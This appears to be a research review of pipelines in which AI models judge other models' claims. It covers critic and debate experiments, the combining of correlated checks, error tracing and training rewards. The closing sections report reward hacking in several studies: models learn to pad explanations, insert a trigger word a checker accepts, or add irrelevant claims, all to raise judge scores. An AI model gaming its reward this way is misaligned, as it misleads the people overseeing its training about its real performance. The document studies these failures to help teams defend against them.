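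The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. The table shows the change in macro F1. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself, based on a sample of correct verdicts on the programming problems and a full review of two puzzle pairings.

| Writer and critic, then judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic | Judge did its own check, without → with critic |
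|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, misses fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false alarms stayed roughly level, so the judges got better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, not just stricter. The gains depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points.

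Most of the improvement came from the critic's knowledge. In the three pairings where the judge improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's score after reading the critique came within three points of the critic's own. In the other two pairings, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judges also checked less for themselves after reading the critique, often just summarising the critic's opinion. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's willingness to check.

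A single critique gave the same measured improvement as a full debate with rebuttals, and the two led to the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser did not close the gap for the larger Qwen pairing, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

### People and AI judges react differently

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also gave the debaters no private sources. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever carried commercial passengers. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic.

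Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically clear, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The group's percentages imply about 92 participants, too few to show that its final accuracy was above chance. Some of the gain could therefore come from people abandoning a false belief without learning to recognise the true claim.

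AI judges had more accurate beliefs to begin with, and debate often failed to improve on them:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically clear. A debate gives a false claim as much space as a true one, which can make a weak judge less accurate than it was before the debate.

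Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. These judges scored so low because they were told to hold true or false beliefs. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5% of the time, whichever side was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58% to 64%.

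### Changing the frame without adding evidence

A few tests come closer to isolating the effect of framing. Carro and colleagues put either a true or a false general belief in the judge's instructions, then showed it the same debates in both cases. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one. Part of this gap arose because the judge was following instructions about what to believe, but the arguments did almost nothing to overcome the false belief. The debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its accuracy with a false belief from 4% to 20%.

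Rahman and colleagues found that giving an AI judge a persona could improve its accuracy. GPT-4o judged debates about COVID-19 correctly 69.8% of the time with no persona, and 77.3% of the time when it played a person with a given background and set of beliefs that the debaters did not know about. The persona supplied no evidence about the claims. They do not report misses and false alarms separately, so the gain could reflect a change in the judge's tendency to call claims true or false.

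The order of speeches may matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that judges favoured whichever debater spoke second, although Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because when debaters speak in turn, the second can answer the first.

The cleanest test is the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, which kept the evidence fixed and varied the description of the recommending model's checks. Such a description is like an adviser's argument without the evidence. People in the other studies often gave in to a confident adviser, but these AI judges became more likely to flag problems. As the description grew more detailed, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected judge but barely changed in the two Claude Opus models.

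When the reviews did not name their restaurant, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the judge could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that explanation and sharply reduced the false alarms. But the three susceptible judges still raised some false alarms, and these still became more common as the account grew longer.

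## How should a pipeline in which models check models' claims be arranged?

Every stage in a checking pipeline costs money and can add errors of its own, as the experiments with critics and debate showed. It therefore makes sense to start with one cheap check of the whole text and add stages only for the errors it misses.

### One cheap check as the baseline

Good evidence supports using a single call with a holistic rubric. In Zhang's tests, it beat splitting the answer on two of three datasets and used fewer tokens on those two. Extra judges add little when one judge is strong. Laddha and colleagues tested every possible three-judge jury from their five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Microsoft's Phi-4 alone, and needed three times as many calls. None of the debates they tested beat its own strongest member.

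One check is probably enough for short answers with a complete reference, where an occasional miss does little harm. The savings can pay for a stronger judge or more human labels. But no later stage can catch an error that the check misses. A team that adds a stage should compare the longer pipeline with the single check on labelled claims, using the same budget for both.

### Stages for the errors it misses

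The table lists six stages that a team could add. They draw on separate experiments, none of which ran the whole sequence. Support for a stage is direct if an experiment tested it while a model judged other models' output. Support is indirect if the evidence comes from another task or from a comparison that changed several things at once, and reasoned if there is only an argument for the stage.

| Stage | Purpose | Support |
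|---|---|---|
| List errors in the whole text, with no expected number | Find candidate errors | Indirect |
| Check each candidate in a fresh call that does not assert a fault | Remove false alarms | Direct for the wording, indirect for the fresh call |
| Find numbers, names and dates in the source before seeing the claim | Catch wrong details that the list left out | Indirect |
| List the important facts in the source and look for each in the text | Catch omissions | Direct, but many misses remain |
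| Read the whole text against the source | Catch misleading combinations | Direct, but detection is weak |
| Send disagreements between stages to people | Settle uncertain cases | Reasoned |

The prompt should let the judge reason before listing errors and should not include an expected number of errors, since stating a number distorted some models' lists in Yang's grammar tests.

The next call gives a judge one candidate claim and the source, and has it decide whether the source supports the claim. The prompt should not mention that an earlier judge found a fault, because Brown and colleagues' judge marked far more errors when told the errors were there than when asked to check for them. The earlier judge's complaint may still contain something useful, so one compromise is to show it only after the neutral check has accepted the claim, and to send the claim to a person if the verdict then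 changes.

This confirmation step can only remove flags, so answer-first checking should cover every important number, name and date, whether or not the list includes it. A mismatch should lead to another check rather than an automatic flag, because more than half of the values that EviSearch deleted after a mismatch were correct.

An omission check makes sense only if the text is supposed to cover the source, and someone should first decide which facts matter. Many omissions will still go undetected, as they did in the medical notes in Fox and colleagues' study.

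The model that reads the whole text looks for events in the wrong order, false causes and people confused with one another. GPT-4o-mini often missed wrongly ordered events even when it read the whole text, so a team should probably use its strongest model for this step.

Human reviewers then settle the claims on which the stages disagree. Recchia and colleagues found that people tend to defer to a model, so reviewers should see the relevant passage and the arguments on both sides, not just a verdict. They should also check a random sample of the claims that every stage accepted, because the stages can agree and still be wrong.

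### How two checks combine

Some of these stages confirm a flag, and others can raise one on their own. The two arrangements have opposite effects. Suppose check 1 misses a share m₁ of wrong claims and flags a share a₁ of correct ones, check 2 has the corresponding rates m₂ and a₂, and the two checks err independently.

If the pipeline flags a claim when either check does, a wrong claim gets through only when both checks miss it. A correct claim escapes only when neither check flags it, which has probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). So:

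miss rate = m₁ × m₂

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the pipeline requires both checks to flag a claim, it catches a wrong claim only when both catch it, which has probability (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). A false alarm needs both checks to make the same mistake. So:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

false-alarm rate = a₁ × a₂

The next table uses illustrative numbers. A report contains 200 claims, 10 of them wrong. Each check misses 30% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones, and a person takes five minutes to review each flagged claim. The table shows averages over many such reports.

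| | One check | Flag if either does | Flag only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims missed | 3.0 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| False alarms | 19.0 | 36.1 | 1.9 |
| Claims flagged | 26.0 | 45.2 | 6.8 |
| Time to review the flags | 2 h 10 min | 3 h 46 min | 34 min |

Reviewing only the disagreements saves less time than one might expect. The checks disagree on 38.4 claims, which take 3 hours 12 minutes to review, and the pipeline flags the other 6.8 automatically. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this leaves 0.9 misses and 1.9 false alarms.

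When errors are independent, the second check also improves discrimination. It raises d' from 1.81 to about 2.2 if either flag counts and 2.3 if both must agree.

### When the checks share mistakes

Two checks rarely err independently, since a confusing passage can mislead both. Suppose that both checks have the same miss rate m and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss a wrong claim is then

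m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

The chance that both flag a correct claim follows the same formula, with a in place of m.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured this correlation in juries that took several votes from the same judge. On 419 adversarial pairs of answers, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

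Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between different models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes, so these nine were worth about 2.2. However many judges joined at that correlation, the panel could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for judges whose errors are equally correlated.

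Applied to the illustrative report, these correlations give the following results:

| Correlation | Either flags: misses, false alarms | Both flag: misses, false alarms | Claims in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 36.1 | 5.1, 1.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.39 | 1.7, 29.4 | 4.3, 8.6 | 23.4 |
| 0.66 | 2.3, 24.8 | 3.7, 13.2 | 13.1 |
| 0.97 | 2.9, 19.5 | 3.1, 18.5 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.97, either rule gives almost the same result as one check, which misses 3 errors and raises 19 false alarms. People who review disagreements see about one claim per report, and both checks accepted nearly all the missed errors. The table assumes that the correlation is the same among wrong claims as among correct ones, but both studies measured it over all errors together, and on tasks other than checking claims in a report.

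Disagreement was still a useful warning in Kohli's study. The panel's majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when they did not. Reviewing every disagreement would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but also 68% of the items. (Many of these items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority choice of 100 people.)

Escalating doubtful verdicts from a cheap judge to stronger ones has a similar limit. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 83 verdicts that the decision model Jev got wrong with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger LLM judges was the same wrong answer. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but if they are right, neither Jev's confidence nor the stronger judges would have exposed these errors.

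Changing the wording for all nine of Kohli's judges left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli did not compare judges working under different framings, so answer-first checking and direct comparison may still make different mistakes, which the staged design relies on. The stages receive different material as well as different wording, which gives some reason to expect different mistakes. A team can measure the correlation between its own stages on a few hundred labelled claims, separately for wrong and correct ones.

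### Finding the stage at fault

A wrong final verdict does not show which stage failed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to find out. One of its test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes this, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule then changed it to "not enough information".

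The researchers separated the pipeline into four operations. Retrieval finds passages, search control decides whether to search again, selection picks up to eight passages for the judge, and judgement returns a verdict. Validation rules can then change the verdict to "not enough information". A Qwen 3.5 model with nine billion parameters judged 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Each claim went through the pipeline twice, once with a small store of evidence selected by human annotators and once with full collections of millions of passages.

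The table shows where the errors arose with a single search, for claims that had annotated evidence.

| Point of failure | Small store | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection left it out | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |

The columns are not fully comparable because, for AVeriTeC, the researchers traced annotators' written answers in the small store but traced only the cited web pages in the full collections. A missing page also does not prove that its absence caused a wrong verdict, since other evidence may have been enough to reach the right one.

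With the small store, 34 claims that should have ended as supported or refuted ended as "not enough information", and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18, so the final verdicts alone made the judge look more cautious than it was. The most damaging rule reviewed claims that seemed to report someone's words. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. In one case it treated the noun "states", in a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states, as a reporting verb. Together, the rules cut accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%.

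More searching would not have fixed these errors. With the small store, the methods that could search repeatedly used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain. The most elaborate one lost 14 to 23 percentage points, partly because the model often failed to produce the structured replies that method required. With the full collections, single-search accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and no repeated-search method recovered the loss.

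The results come from one small model, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing their system. However, when ten judges from eight model families read identical evidence, all of them sometimes abstained on claims with a definite label. Across the ten judges, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added only 22. In 27 cases, a judge's verdict contradicted all of its confident assessments of individual passages. Basing the verdict on those assessments would have given the right answer in 19 of the 27 cases.

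A team can trace errors through the stages above in the same way if it saves what each call received, the raw reply, and the verdict before and after every rule. For each missed error, the team can then check whether the listing judge named the claim, whether the next judge had the right passage, and whether a later rule removed a correct flag. The team should also repeat some calls unchanged. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the single search on the small store, 20 of 293 verdicts changed even though the judge received identical requests.

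### Screening outputs and measuring error rates

When people read every flag, the right balance depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the illustrative report with independent errors, flagging claims that fail either check catches 4.2 more wrong claims than flagging only those that fail both, but it raises 34.2 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra catch. Catching a wrong drug dose could justify that many false alarms, but catching a small slip in a product description probably would not. Reviewers may also start to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, which is why OpenAI accepted more misses in its code reviewer.

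A pipeline used to estimate the share of claims that are wrong doesn't need a particular balance between missed errors and false alarms, because correcting for the checks' known error rates removes the bias. Jain and colleagues used the same correction for their agreeable judges. Uncertainty in the checks' error rates matters more. Suppose a pipeline checks 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, and people have labelled 100 wrong claims and 100 correct ones to measure those rates. With the two illustrative checks, the estimated share of wrong claims has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if either flag counts and about 2 if both checks must flag a claim. Requiring both flags misses half of the wrong claims, but it makes false alarms so rare that they add little uncertainty. The labelled claims have to be chosen at random, because those on which the checks disagree would represent only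 the hardest cases.

### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the judge regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to write more of them, and the judge's error then affects every later version of the model.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Random errors weaken the training signal by multiplying it by H − F, the same quantity that appears in the correction for error rates. The model learns more slowly as H − F shrinks and learns nothing when it is zero. In one of the studies, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of the training questions had reversed rewards, and 76% when all the rewards were right. In the illustrative example, H − F is 0.72 if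 either check can flag a claim and 0.48 if both must agree, so letting either check flag a claim gives a stronger training signal as well as fewer misses.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In an arithmetic experiment covered by the survey, a model trained with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. False alarms can also do harm if they cluster. One judge in the survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. That pattern could discourage a model from solving hard problems correctly.

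A checker's miss rate before training does not reliably predict how much it will harm the model it helps train. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested one checker that accepted wrong numbers within a certain range on either side of the right answer, and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker let through fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

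*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a setting where software could calculate the true score exactly. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One checker rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. Its score from the checker reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score raised it to 0.87.

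Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. These measures, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would occur, but not how severe. A team can audit its own judge in a similar way by writing padded, vague and partly correct answers and seeing which ones the judge prefers to better answers.

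Rewards based on checking separate claims can have the same loophole. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual. In one method, the reward depends mainly on how many claims are supported and gives little weight to relevance, so true but irrelevant claims raise it. The model trained on this reward included such claims in 36% of its biographies. This is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit the loophole, because the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares and the reproduction used only a tenth of the original training.

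*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about judges that check separate criteria. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. During training, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged its answers against a list of criteria, and three frontier models judged the same answers for comparison. At regular points, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were ones that all three frontier models rejected.

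| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, treated implied points as stated, or accepted content that was only on the same topic. A more accurate judge made these mistakes less often but could still make them.

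Accurate checking of the criteria was not enough either. With the better judge, reference models that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while those that judged without them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct. Using an omission check as the main reward is therefore risky, because a model can satisfy it by adding material, some of it false. The reward also needs a check on what the answer adds.

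An inexpensive judge can be good enough for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges. Training with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced, on average, 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each setting. Checking 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. The judge that agreed more closely with the reference judges was not always the better one for training. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that less accurate ratings could train a better model. The weakest judge left the smallest model well below its untrained score. Qwen3 8B agreed fairly well with the reference judges, but training with it as the judge also lowered scores.

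These results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, because a cheap judge is not necessarily lenient. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% of each. Plesner and colleagues also scored the trained models with criteria from the same benchmarks, so they would not have detected a decline in qualities the criteria leave out.

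During training, a pipeline should favor catching errors, and the team should keep some checks out of the reward. A separate judge and regular human reviews of the newest outputs can reveal a weakness in the training judge that the model has started to exploit. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's scores were still near their peak at the end, but performance on a separate health benchmark had peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.
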